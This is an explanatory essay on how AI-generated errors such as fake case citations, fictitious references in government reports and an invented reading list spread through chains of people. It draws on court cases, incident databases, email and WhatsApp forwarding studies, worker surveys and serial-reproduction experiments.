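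On 30 June, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) explains in his letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His staff then issued an early draft of the opinion without the usual reviews. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the company's lawyer found that the opinion reported the opposite of the actual outcome in three cases. He also found quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and others attributed to the defendants that nobody had alleged they said.

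By then, lawyers for shareholders in another drug company's case had cited the opinion as authority. The opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. In a letter of 22 July, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, the CorMedix lawyer mentioned that the problems were already being argued in a parallel suit. The citation risked a second mistaken ruling, but it also exposed the opinion to a second set of lawyers with a reason to check it.

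Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, 23 days after issuing it. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion in late August again declined to dismiss the suit. The false citations therefore had not changed the result, at least in his own judgment.

In Mississippi, Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate (2025) states that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original order, and that this order too was an early draft that had not gone through review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that the two judges' orders, between them, misquoted state law and named people who did not appear in the case.

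Neither judge explained the AI use in his first correction. Neals said his opinion had been entered in error, and Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" in an order of 1 August. The litigants quickly learned that the text was wrong, but the judges explained why only after a senator asked.

The remedies would catch different errors. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing, although the intern had already broken the unwritten one, and he strengthened his review of drafts. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff must print every cited case from a legal database and attach it. Printing the cases would expose an invented one, no matter who or what invented it, but the second clerk would have to read the printout to notice that a draft had reversed a real case's outcome.

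Asking another AI tool is a weaker check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that AI legal research tools that look up documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may well do better.

### Official and commissioned reports

A policy document usually goes through more reviewers than a court filing, but those reviewers may all lack an opposing lawyer's motive to check the references. South Africa's draft national AI policy went through departmental review and two rounds of Cabinet approval, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). The government published it on 10 April and withdrew it on 26 April. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious.

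The civil rights group Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April, and the news site News24 published its findings the next day. iAfrica reports that the letter prompted News24's investigation, and that Malatsi later told Parliament his department had learned of the problem from the media.

The source of the fake references was still uncertain a month later. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department's director-general traced them to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When a committee chair asked whether the fake references in the policy came from that document, she would not confirm it. Two suspended officials had separately acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it.

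These explanations call for different safeguards. If ChatGPT added the references during editing, a rule requiring officials to disclose AI use might have prompted someone to check them. If the officials copied them from the Chilean document, they could have fully disclosed their own AI use without knowing that the references were false. Looking up the references would have exposed the problem in either case, and the department says it wants verification as well as disclosure.

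The South African Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* describes a worse case from the same month, which involved a white paper on immigration that Cabinet had recently approved. Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) reports that News24 found hallucinations in 102 of the white paper's 148 references. The department said that the body of the paper did not cite them, and it withdrew the reference list. It is unclear whether Cabinet saw the list before approving the paper.

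Consultants add another organization to the chain. A round-up by the news site Rest of World describes two reports by the consultancy Deloitte. One was for Australia's employment department. Academics and the *Australian Financial Review* raised concerns about it in August 2025. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in its references, issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. The other was a 526-page health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The news outlet *The Independent* found fake citations in it in November 2025. The province now asks bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

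Rest of World's other cases come from public bodies. In one of two flawed reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, university researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. The US government's May 2025 report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. *The Washington Post* found a possible sign of AI use that had been left in the report by accident, a marker in some web addresses that people often associate with ChatGPT. The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version within hours.

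To estimate how well a quick check would have worked, suppose a reviewer had looked up five randomly chosen references from each document.

| Document | Faulty references | Chance that five checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 24% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | At least 38% |
| South Africa's immigration white paper | 102 of 148 | Over 99% |

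Looking up five references would almost certainly have turned up an error in the white paper's list, but would probably have missed the errors in the other two. A reviewer who wants to catch a few fakes in a long list has to check most of it.

### A reading list from a supplier

Newspapers that buy ready-made material also rely on their supplier's checks. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist, though the list credited them to real authors. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it. He supplied it to King Features, a syndication company, which distributed it to the *Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

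The list went from the writer to the syndicator, then to more than one newspaper, and then to readers. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. An editor who searched for a few of the titles would have found the problem, and readers soon found it. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the newspapers removed the section from their digital editions.

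### Following one invented reference

An invented reference can help show that one document drew on another. Two reports may cite the same real book because both authors read it, but that cannot explain why they cite the same nonexistent book. In Georgia, the same two fictitious cases appear in Lynch's filing and in the court's order, which is good evidence that one document drew on the other.

A fake reference shared by scholarly papers is weaker evidence of copying, because two authors who ask the same model similar questions may independently receive the same plausible title. A count of papers that share a fake reference therefore mixes copying with repeated invention. To separate them, a researcher would need the dates of the papers and details that a model is unlikely to reproduce twice, such as an odd misspelling or the same run of neighbouring references. The drafts would help more,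 but authors rarely publish them.

Correcting a fake reference can also spread it further. The Georgia appeal judges listed 12 invented cases by name in an appendix to their opinion, so those names now appear in a genuine judgment. People who read the appendix will understand why the names are there, but software that collects case names from judgments may not distinguish them from real ones. The UNC Law Library article examines how legal databases have chosen to represent invented cases.

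### How incident databases record these events

General databases of AI incidents cover far more than citations, but they describe each event in terms of a few roles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, covers the South African white paper in *Incident 1548*. The entry lists the South African Department of Home Affairs as the "Deployer", meaning the organization that used the system. The database's page for citizenship, immigration, and refugee policy stakeholders lists them as affected by the incident.

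Neither role fits a person who receives the text, believes it and passes it on. The entry's description mentions that Cabinet had approved the white paper, but to count the hops, a reader would have to reconstruct the route from it and the linked news reports.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news coverage automatically. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system has contributed to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. By these definitions, a legal case invented by an AI is an incident if it makes a litigant lose a hearing, but at most a hazard if a clerk deletes it before filing. Newspapers will hardly ever report the cases that are deleted. The monitor sorts events by features such as the type of harm and who suffered it, but its categories do not record how an output passed from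 person to person before the harm.

Charlotin's database comes somewhat closer, because its column for the party using AI can list more than one kind of person. An analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society used that column to select entries for lawyers, federal defenders and paralegals. A researcher could use the entries that list more than one kind of person to find cases where an AI output may have passed between people, but would have to read each decision to learn the order of events.

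### Why the collections overstate failed checks

The table below compares the main cases. The hop count starts at the AI user, or the earliest known author, and ends at the last readers known to have received the error. A range means it is unclear whether anyone else in the judge's office read the draft before it went out.

| Case | Hops | Who should have caught it | Who did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
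| *Shahid v. Esaam* | 2 | The lawyer, then the trial judge | The opposing party, on appeal | Order vacated, $2,500 penalty |
| Neals's CorMedix opinion | 2–3 | Reviewers in his office | Opposing lawyers in two suits | Opinion withdrawn and replaced |
| Wingate's restraining order | 1–2 | Reviewers in his office | The defendants | Order replaced after three days |
| Deloitte, Australia | At least 2 | Deloitte and the department | Academics and a newspaper | Correction, partial refund |
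| Deloitte, Canada | At least 2 | Deloitte and the province | A news outlet | Correction, new disclosure terms |
| South Africa's AI policy | At least 3 | The department, then Cabinet | A civil rights group and News24 | Policy withdrawn, two suspensions |
| South Africa's white paper | At least 1 | The department | Unclear; News24 published a count | List withdrawn, two suspensions |
| US children's health report | Unclear | The officials who issued it | Journalists | Corrected version within hours |
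| ENISA report | Unclear | The agency | University researchers | Agency admitted the errors |
| Summer reading list | 3 | The syndicator and the newspapers | Readers | Section removed, writer dropped |

Wherever the table identifies who caught the error, it was someone outside the group that prepared or approved the document. This is weak evidence that internal review does not work, because errors caught internally would rarely appear in these collections. Suppose 100 reports each contain an invented reference, and each report passes through three reviewers who independently catch half of the errors that reach them. Only 12 or 13 of the reports would be published with the error. A collection of published errors would show three failed reviews in every case, although the reviewers had caught about 87% of the errors.

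The hop counts are also skewed, because they mostly reflect how courts, ministries and newspapers issue documents. Those institutions publish what they produce. A chatbot's answer that passes through six people's private email may never appear in a collection, even though its chain may be longer than any in the table.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. The number of recorded court cases is roughly

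$$C = N \times d \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings with invented material, $d$ is the chance that a court notices and writes about it, and $f$ is the chance that a collector finds the decision. Charlotin's quarterly count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The same fall would occur if $N$ had halved while $d \times f$ rose by 63%, or if $N$ had not changed and judges had become 19% less likely to mention a fake citation. Charlotin's explanation, that the tools have improved, is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

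Checking a set of documents instead of relying on complaints would avoid part of this problem. According to the AI Incident Database, the South African Department of Home Affairs has commissioned an independent review of its policy documents dating from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, onward. If the reviewers check every reference and publish their totals, they will also count the documents without errors, which would give an error rate for one department. The review would still miss errors that officials removed from earlier drafts.

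## What message records and worker surveys show about forwarding

Court files and newspaper stories mostly record chains of forwarding that ended badly. Message records also include chains that stopped early without causing harm, so they give a better idea of how far an ordinary message travels. But few of these records show which messages came from an AI system, and the main studies of forwarded email are older than chatbots. Those studies describe the channels that AI output now passes through, while most of what is known about the output itself comes from surveys of workers.

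### Forwarded email inside companies

For *Information Flow in Social Groups*, a paper from the early 2000s, Wu, Huberman and colleagues searched the mailboxes of 40 volunteers, 30 of them at HP Labs, a corporate research laboratory. They found 3,401 attachments and 6,370 web links in messages that someone had forwarded at least once. Only 5% of the attachments and 10% of the links had reached more than one of the 40 people, and only 47 items had reached more than five. Fourteen of those 47 were advertisements that free email services had added to the bottom of messages.

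Forty mailboxes can't show an item's full audience. Suppose the volunteers were a tenth of the potential recipients, and each item reached ten of those recipients at random. Of the items that appeared in any volunteer's mailbox, about 60% would appear in only one. The study therefore shows that few items spread widely, but it probably makes the typical audience look smaller than it was.

Wu and colleagues thought items stop spreading because people forward what they expect the recipient to care about, and coworkers far apart in an organization share fewer interests. They tested this idea in a simulation that used a week of HP Labs' real email log, with 120,000 entries and more than 7,000 recipients. When every email had the same chance of passing an item on, large outbreaks were possible even if that chance was below 1%. The researchers then made the chance fall with distance in the company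 hierarchy, so that a coworker four steps away was about one eleventh as likely to receive the item as an immediate boss. Large outbreaks now required a 20% chance between close coworkers, and even at 100% they stopped at about 50 people. The researchers based this decline roughly on how quickly Stanford students' homepages became less alike as more links separated them, and did not measure it in email.

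A later, much larger study, *Information Spreading in Context* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2011), collected two years of email from 8,952 volunteers at a technology company with over 400,000 employees. The researchers found forwarded messages by looking for "Fw:" at the start of the subject line, then grouped messages with the same subject to reconstruct who had sent what to whom. This produced 9,623 threads, and they analyzed the full structure of more than 2,000 of them.

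Almost 95% of those threads ended after the original email and one round of forwarding. None had more than four steps, including the original email. The invented bus company case, with its two hops, was about as long as a typical forwarded thread.

The researchers reproduced these shapes with a simple model. Each recipient forwards an email with probability 0.012, and anyone who does so picks a number of recipients at random from the numbers seen in ordinary email. The branching number is then 0.012 times the average number of recipients. If that average were five, the branching number would be 0.06, and the average would have to be about 83 for the branching number to reach 1. The model also accounts for the short threads, because if a forward goes to about four people, the chance that at least one of them forwards it again is $1 - 0.988^4$, or about 5%.

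Some features of the workplace did predict who forwarded to whom:

- Emails that people forwarded tended to come from someone who wrote to them less often, and they tended to send them on to someone they wrote to more often.
- People were more likely to forward material outside their own expertise, usually to someone who knew the subject better.
- Forwarding was less common when the original sender and the forwarder were at the same level of the hierarchy, and more common when they were far apart in the organization.
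- Well-connected employees did not forward to more people than others did.

The most worrying finding for confidential documents is that 38% of the forwarded threads involved more than one department. Even a short chain can take a document out of the group it was meant for. Managers sent 43% of the forwarded emails, so a forwarding rule that exempts managers would miss much of the forwarding.

The threads may have been longer than the records show. The volunteers were about 2% of the company, and the records could miss a forward by anyone else. Wang and colleagues checked that other email collections had a similar spread in the number of recipients, but this doesn't show that their own threads were complete. The method also missed anyone who, like the bus company's manager, pasted a paragraph into a new email, because the subject line would not begin with "Fw:". The researchers did not keep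 the original wording of the emails, and they left how information changes along the way to future work.

If AI summaries spread the way ordinary office email does, a label would usually have to survive only one or two forwards to reach most readers. This assumes that people use the forward button, which someone who wants to present a summary as their own has a reason to avoid.

### Chain letters hundreds of steps long

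Outside companies, the best-known record shows almost the opposite pattern. In 2002 and 2003, an email petition against the coming war in Iraq circulated with instructions to add one's name to the bottom of a list and forward the email to friends, so every copy carried a record of its path. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, found 637 copies with different lists in public mailing-list archives and combined them into a family tree.

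The lists needed cleaning first. Some people had replaced names with those of political figures. In other copies, blocks of names were out of order, missing or repeated, and one copy combined the endings of two others. If a simple list of names changes this much, there is little reason to expect a paragraph of hedged prose to stay intact.

The final tree had 18,119 people. Half of them were at least 288 steps from the start, yet no step contained more than 82 people, and 94% of the signers had exactly one visible successor. A second petition, about funding for US public broadcasting, had a similar shape. Both petitions grew out of hoaxes or misunderstandings, but almost all the signers seem to have believed them.

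Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried to reproduce the tree by simulating a letter on a real online social network. When 35% of recipients forwarded the letter to all their friends at once, the typical signer was only five steps from the start and the widest step held thousands of people. The simulation matched the tree much better when people waited different lengths of time before answering and most participants replied to everyone on the email they had received instead of writing to their own friends. Groups of friends then added their names one after another to the same copy, making a long list.

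This could well have happened, but the researchers had almost no message headers showing who wrote to whom. They therefore could not check whether people replied to the group 95% of the time, as their best match required. Golub and Jackson (2010) found a simpler explanation.

### Why the observed chains are so unusual

Golub and Jackson assumed that each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, each of whom independently decides whether to sign it and send it on. They set the chance of signing just below 1 in 30, so the branching number (the average number of new signers each signer brings in) was 2,441/2,442, just below 1. Their model leaves out delays, group replies and circles of friends.

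Luck alone makes chains like this vary enormously in length. The table gives approximate probabilities under the assumptions, for this petition and for a slightly less popular one.

| | Branching number 0.9 | Branching number just below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At most two signers, including the first | 55% | 50% |
| At least 100 signers | 1.7% | 8% |
| At least 2,442 signers | About 1 in a billion | 1.6% |

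Half of the petitions in the second column end almost immediately, and about one in 60 reaches 2,442 people, the size of the part of the public broadcasting tree that Golub and Jackson tried to match. A researcher who searches the web years later will find the one that spread widely. Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010) quotes Golub and Jackson's main paper as saying that most chains "have virtually no chance of being observed".

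A petition that reaches thousands of people by luck is also likely to pass through many steps, because each signer brings in only about one more on average. The simulations that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg rejected had faster growth. Even when people wrote to only four or five friends, each signer brought in roughly 1.4 to 1.75 more, before allowing for friends in common. A chain like that either dies early or spreads out very fast.

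Researchers can reconstruct the tree only from copies that people posted, which makes it look even thinner. Someone may have recruited five signers, but four of them will be missing from the record if nobody further down their branches posted a copy. Golub and Jackson simulated this by revealing only about 70 copies from each tree. They generated 10,000 partly visible trees of the right size, and the depth, width and number of visible successors were all close to those of the real petition.

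Simple counting explains most of the 94% figure in the Iraq tree. The tree's visible branches end in 557 posted copies, and a tree with 557 ends can fork at most 556 times. At least 17,006 of the 18,119 signers, or 93.9%, must therefore have exactly one visible successor, whatever people did with the letter. The figure largely reflects how few copies the researchers found and is very weak evidence of how people forward email.

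The depth is harder to dismiss, because the posted letters did carry hundreds of names. The selection argument does change how often we should expect such depth. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had also discarded the simulated letters that failed to spread, and they noted that only a tiny fraction grew large enough under their best settings. Both models fit the tree, so the tree alone can't settle which is right. *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, a later paper by Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell, gave the first rigorous explanation for some of the odd shapes and a method for estimating the size of a whole tree from the visible part.

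The findings on office email and chain letters conflict less than they first appear to, because the company records sampled forwarded threads of every size, while the petition records contained only very large ones. *Social Contagion* (2012), which also reviews this apparent conflict, mentions a large study of product recommendations in which most chains ended after one or two steps. Petitions also have an advantage in spreading because they include an instruction to forward them. Few AI summaries do, so a typical one probably goes no further than an ordinary email, although a very small number could go hundreds of steps.

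### How WhatsApp counts forwards it cannot read

Messaging apps make forwarding easier than email does, and they are harder to study. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It can still limit forwarding because each message carries a hidden counter, according to *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, an article on the specialist site WABetaInfo. The counter goes up when someone forwards the message, but it does not record who wrote or sent it. Once the counter reaches five, the app shows a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times".

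Each copy of a message has its own count of the forwards that led to it, so the count doesn't measure how many people have seen the message. If someone forwards a new photograph to 20 groups, each copy has a count of one, even though thousands of people may see it. A joke that five people forward one after another gets the notice on the last copy. Someone who saves the photograph and posts it as a new message starts a new count.

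The largest set of counts comes from India. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analyzes more than five million messages from 5,953 groups, which 3,500 people in the state of Uttar Pradesh agreed to share between October 2023 and June 2024. The percentages below exclude messages for which the paper gives no count.

| Times forwarded | Messages | Share of all | Share of forwarded messages |
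|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,629,277 | 75.8% | |
| 1 | 803,607 | 16.8% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 179,204 | 3.7% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 70,262 | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 34,192 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 or more | 74,037 | 1.5% | 6.4% |

About seven in ten forwarded messages had been forwarded only once within the app. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) found a similarly small share of frequently forwarded messages in an earlier collection from Brazil and India, around 1% of the total in each country. Forwards of any kind were much more common in India than in Brazil.

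The table also shows where the simple branching model fails. The number of messages at two forwards is 22% of the number at one, the number at three is 39% of the number at two, and the number at four is 49% of the number at three. These percentages would be equal if every message had the same branching number. The most likely reason they rise is that messages differ in appeal, and people stop forwarding the dull ones early. A message that has already made four hops is therefore more likely to make a fifth than a new message is to make its first. Neither the office email nor the petitions had enough long chains of different kinds to show this.

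Liu and colleagues could see when a message arrived in a group, but not where it came from. WhatsApp itself can't trace the whole path either. They inferred the links between groups from timing and estimated the rest of the forwarding tree, assuming they had observed about 2% of the groups. A fact-checker classified viral messages from the last three months of 2023 and marked 401 as misinformation.

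The researchers estimated that each group that received misinformation passed it to 3.68 others on average, through 4.86 layers of groups. The figures for harmless viral messages were 3.47 and 4.77. These small differences compound, so a full tree would have about 770 groups for misinformation and about 530 for harmless messages. The exact sizes are unreliable, though, because the method overestimated depth by 17% to 25% when the researchers tested it on simulated short chains of about six layers. That error is larger than the difference in depth between the two kinds of message, although it may affect both equally.

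### What the forwarding limits do

WhatsApp has tightened its rules on forwarding several times. It tested a limit of five chats at once in India, where people forward the most, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*. Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions* covers the later steps. It contains the company's answers to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, along with the foundation's comments.

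| Year | Rule | Effect that WhatsApp reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | People can forward a message to at most five chats at once | Forwards fell by over 25% |
| 2020 | A message already forwarded five times can go to only one chat at once | Such messages fell by over 70% |
| 2022 | A message already forwarded once can go to only one group at once | None given |

WhatsApp reported these numbers itself and has not explained how it separated the effect of each rule from everything else that was happening. The 70% fall is also hard to interpret because WhatsApp counted only messages flagged with a high forwarding count. If people responded to the new limit by saving pictures and sending them as new messages, the number of flagged messages would fall while the pictures kept spreading.

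Evidence suggests that this gap is large. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political discussion groups in Brazil. It found that users could easily get around the limits, and that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had flagged did not carry the flag. Some of those copies may not yet have reached their fifth forward, but their readers still saw no notice that the content had gone viral.

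A message can keep spreading even when everyone obeys the one-chat rule, because a chat can be a large group. The median group in the Indian data had 104 members. Suppose 1.2% of readers forward a message, as in the company that Wang and colleagues studied, and each sends it to one group of that size. If the groups had no members in common, the branching number would be 0.012 × 103, or about 1.2. The message would still spread, but more slowly than if each person had sent it to five groups. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion using an epidemic model and real data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The five-chat limit could delay misinformation considerably, but it could not stop highly viral content in public groups.

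A delay may still help, for instance if it gives a correction time to spread. It is less clear whether the notice itself makes people more careful. WhatsApp says the double arrow shows that a message did not come from a close contact, which gives readers a hint about its source but doesn't tell them whether it is true. The company told Mozilla that more complicated wording tested worse, especially with people who read poorly, but Mozilla pointed out that outside researchers have not seen the tests.

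The counter is a precedent for labeling AI output because the app attaches a fact about a message's history to every forwarded copy without reading the content or identifying anyone. An AI notice could in principle travel the same way. As with the counter, people could lose the notice by copying the text or saving the picture.

None of the counts above separates AI-made messages from others. Kiran Garimella, who also worked on the Uttar Pradesh study, and Simon Chauchard looked for AI-made messages and reported their results in *Nature* in 2024. Among 1,858 messages that Indian users had shared with them and that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, they found AI-generated content in roughly 1%. The messages date from 2023, when convincing AI video was still rare, so the share today is probably much higher. The method also depends on people spotting AI content, which is harder in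 a paragraph of text than in a strange-looking picture, so a message that a chatbot helped to write would most likely have counted as human-written.

### AI-written work between colleagues

Surveys can cover cases that message records miss, such as when an employee pastes a chatbot's answer into an email without saying so. Researchers can survey the people who send such work or the people who receive it, and the two groups give different kinds of answers.

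The best-known survey of recipients is from September 2025. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and researchers at Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", their word for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month. Those people estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received. If the other 60% received none, the average across all respondents was about 6%.

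Workslop mostly passed between colleagues at the same level, but 18% of it went from staff to their managers and 16% came from managers or more senior people. Recipients said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. About half thought less of the sender's ability or reliability, which gives people a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

The survey may have overcounted workslop, because it asked recipients about work they believed AI had produced, and nobody checked whether they were right. Tired people did bad work before chatbots existed, and recipients can now easily explain such work by calling it workslop. Suppose colleagues send 100 documents, half of them written with AI, and 10% of each half are poor. If readers blame AI for eight of the ten poor documents, the survey will report eight cases of workslop when there were only five, which is 60% too many.

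Guessing causes a second problem, which matters more for forwarding chains. By definition, the survey counts only AI work that someone noticed and disliked, so it leaves out complete provenance loss. For example, a reader won't mention a well-written AI report with an invented figure, because it doesn't look like workslop. The survey also covers only the first recipient, so it doesn't measure how much workslop people forwarded before they recognized it.

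Researchers can avoid the guesswork by asking senders, who know whether they used AI. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran the largest survey of this kind, led by the university, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees, 57% said they had passed off AI work as their own, 66% said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

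If those percentages describe the same group of employees, at least 23% must have both hidden their use of AI and failed to check its output, because 57% and 66% add up to 123%. The survey does not show how many did both with the same piece of work, which is the combination most likely to send a hidden error down a chain. Someone might openly use AI for one report without checking it, then carefully check another document but hide the AI's part in it.

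Senders may also underreport hidden AI use because admitting to it is embarrassing. In addition, people differ in what they consider AI-generated. Some will count an email whose grammar a chatbot corrected, while others will count only a report that a chatbot wrote from start to finish.

The same problem affects the 2026 poll for WalkMe, in which the share of US workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell by a third in a year. Workers may have become more open as employers have written policies and stopped treating AI as cheating. But as AI becomes a normal part of office software, workers may also stop thinking of its output as something they could pass off, just as they don't think of a spellchecker's corrections that way. In that case, fewer workers would admit to hiding their use of AI, but readers would know no more than before about where a text came from.

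The sponsors also have an interest in the subject. BetterUp sells training for managers and staff, KPMG advises companies on AI, and WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software. This doesn't invalidate the results, and university researchers took part in the BetterUp and KPMG surveys. But the sponsors' businesses help explain why the questions focus on problems that an employer could buy help with, such as wasted time and poor training, and not on what happened to a document after the second person sent it to the third.

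A better study would combine a survey with records. With employees' consent, a company could log when a chatbot produced a passage, look for the same wording in later emails and documents, and ask the recipients where they thought it came from. Their answers would show how often readers miss AI text and how often they wrongly suspect it. The study would need strict privacy rules because it would involve reading people's mail, and researchers still couldn't trace a passage once someone had thoroughly rewritten it.

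### What AI developers can see

Only the company that runs the chatbot, of everyone in the chain, has a record of the original request and answer. OpenAI uses these records to investigate abuse and publishes reports on some of the cases. *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026) describes one case in which investigators connected a private account to public events.

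The user, whom OpenAI identified as a Chinese law enforcement official, used ChatGPT as a diary of a campaign against Chinese dissidents abroad. One entry described spreading a false report of a dissident's death, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. The investigators found that rumors of the dissident's death had appeared online in 2023.

Other tools had produced much of the campaign's content. OpenAI matched the user's description of events to activity outside the chat, which it could do because the user was unusually forthcoming. The example shows that an AI company can learn about an operation from a chat log, but not that it can follow its own model's output.

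Another part of the case shows that a match between a model's output and later posts can be misleading. The same user asked ChatGPT for a plan to turn public opinion against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, partly by stirring up anger over US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. Hashtags attacking Takaichi and complaining about the tariffs still appeared on a Japanese forum as she took office, so the user or someone else must have posted them without a plan from ChatGPT. If it had supplied one, readers might have concluded that the plan led to the posts.

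Matching works best when someone publicly posts a long, distinctive passage without changing it. The developer can then see the first and last points in the chain, but not who forwarded the text in between, whether those people believed it, or how many others received it and did nothing. Most office work doesn't end in a public post, so the developer sees only the first point. The developer could not have learned from the chatbot's logs what happened to the bus driver.

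Closer monitoring by developers would help only a little with this, and it would create a privacy problem. To follow an answer into private email, a company would need access to correspondence between people who may never have used its product. It would then receive personal information that those people had not agreed to share with it.

Researchers outside the companies have not filled the gap. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm that generative AI might do to public information. (Nimmo also investigates threats for OpenAI and appears in CNN's story.) Only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics, using surveys or experiments to test, for example, whether people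 could recognize AI content or whether it affected their memory. The review is almost two years old, so the number has probably grown.

According to Lai and colleagues, measuring a change caused by AI requires knowing which content is AI-made, knowing what things were like before, and accounting for other causes. Forwarding makes all three difficult. People strip out the signs of AI as they pass a text along, few organizations recorded how often false claims circulated in their email before 2022, and a reader who makes a bad decision has usually relied on more than one document.

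They expect more progress in closed systems that already keep good records, such as hospitals and courts. If a hospital recorded which medical notes AI had drafted, researchers could compare them with the diagnoses and outcomes that followed. The data would not include patients who asked a chatbot about their symptoms at home, unless they told the doctor.

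## Experiments that pass a text from one reader to the next

In a transmission experiment, a researcher gives a text to one participant, gives that participant's version to the next, and keeps every version. The researcher can then see where a detail disappeared or changed. Message records show where a text went, and surveys show what people admit to doing with it, but neither usually preserves the wording at each step.

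The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method in *Remembering* (1932) and called it serial reproduction. His British participants retold a Native American story, which gradually changed to fit their own culture. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used similar chains in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) and found that accounts became shorter and simpler as people passed them on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeated passing can amplify a slight bias that each participant has. The final text in a very long chain may therefore reflect the people or models in the chain more than it reflects the original text.

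### Risk information in human chains

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how a warning changes as people talk about it. The first person in each of their 15 chains spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. The researchers then switched off the computer and brought in a second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The chains had 7 to 12 people, and the analysis covered no more than the first ten in each.

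The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first reader mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen of those came up again in the next conversation, and three lasted to the end, all distorted. People along the chain introduced seven more, two of which lasted to the end.

Across all the chains, information disappeared fastest in the first two handovers. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also diverged, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. By the tenth position, on average 87% of the information in one chain was missing from another, up from 53% at the start.

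Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth person in the chain, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Speakers who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to shift the message further toward danger, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.25).

This may reflect the participants' existing worry about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a general preference for bad news. In the researchers' simulations, a chain amplifies whatever most of its members already believe, so a group that starts out relaxed amplifies reassurance.

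The evidence that listeners adopted the speaker's view is weaker than the reported correlation suggests. The researchers compared how far each person's opinion moved with how far the message lay from that person's starting opinion, and found a correlation of 0.55. But both measures are calculated by subtracting the starting opinion, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if starting opinions, final opinions and messages were unrelated and equally varied. The researchers also used opinions about chemicals in general as the starting point, because the participants knew nothing useful about triclosan.

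### Whether the source survives retelling

People who retell a rumor often say where they heard it, but not accurately. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, gave 1,824 participants in four studies a rumor and asked them to pass it on. Participants who were told that the rumor came from a friend of a friend said it came from "a friend", which removed one person from the chain. This change, which the researchers call source shortening, made the rumor seem more plausible and people more willing to share it.

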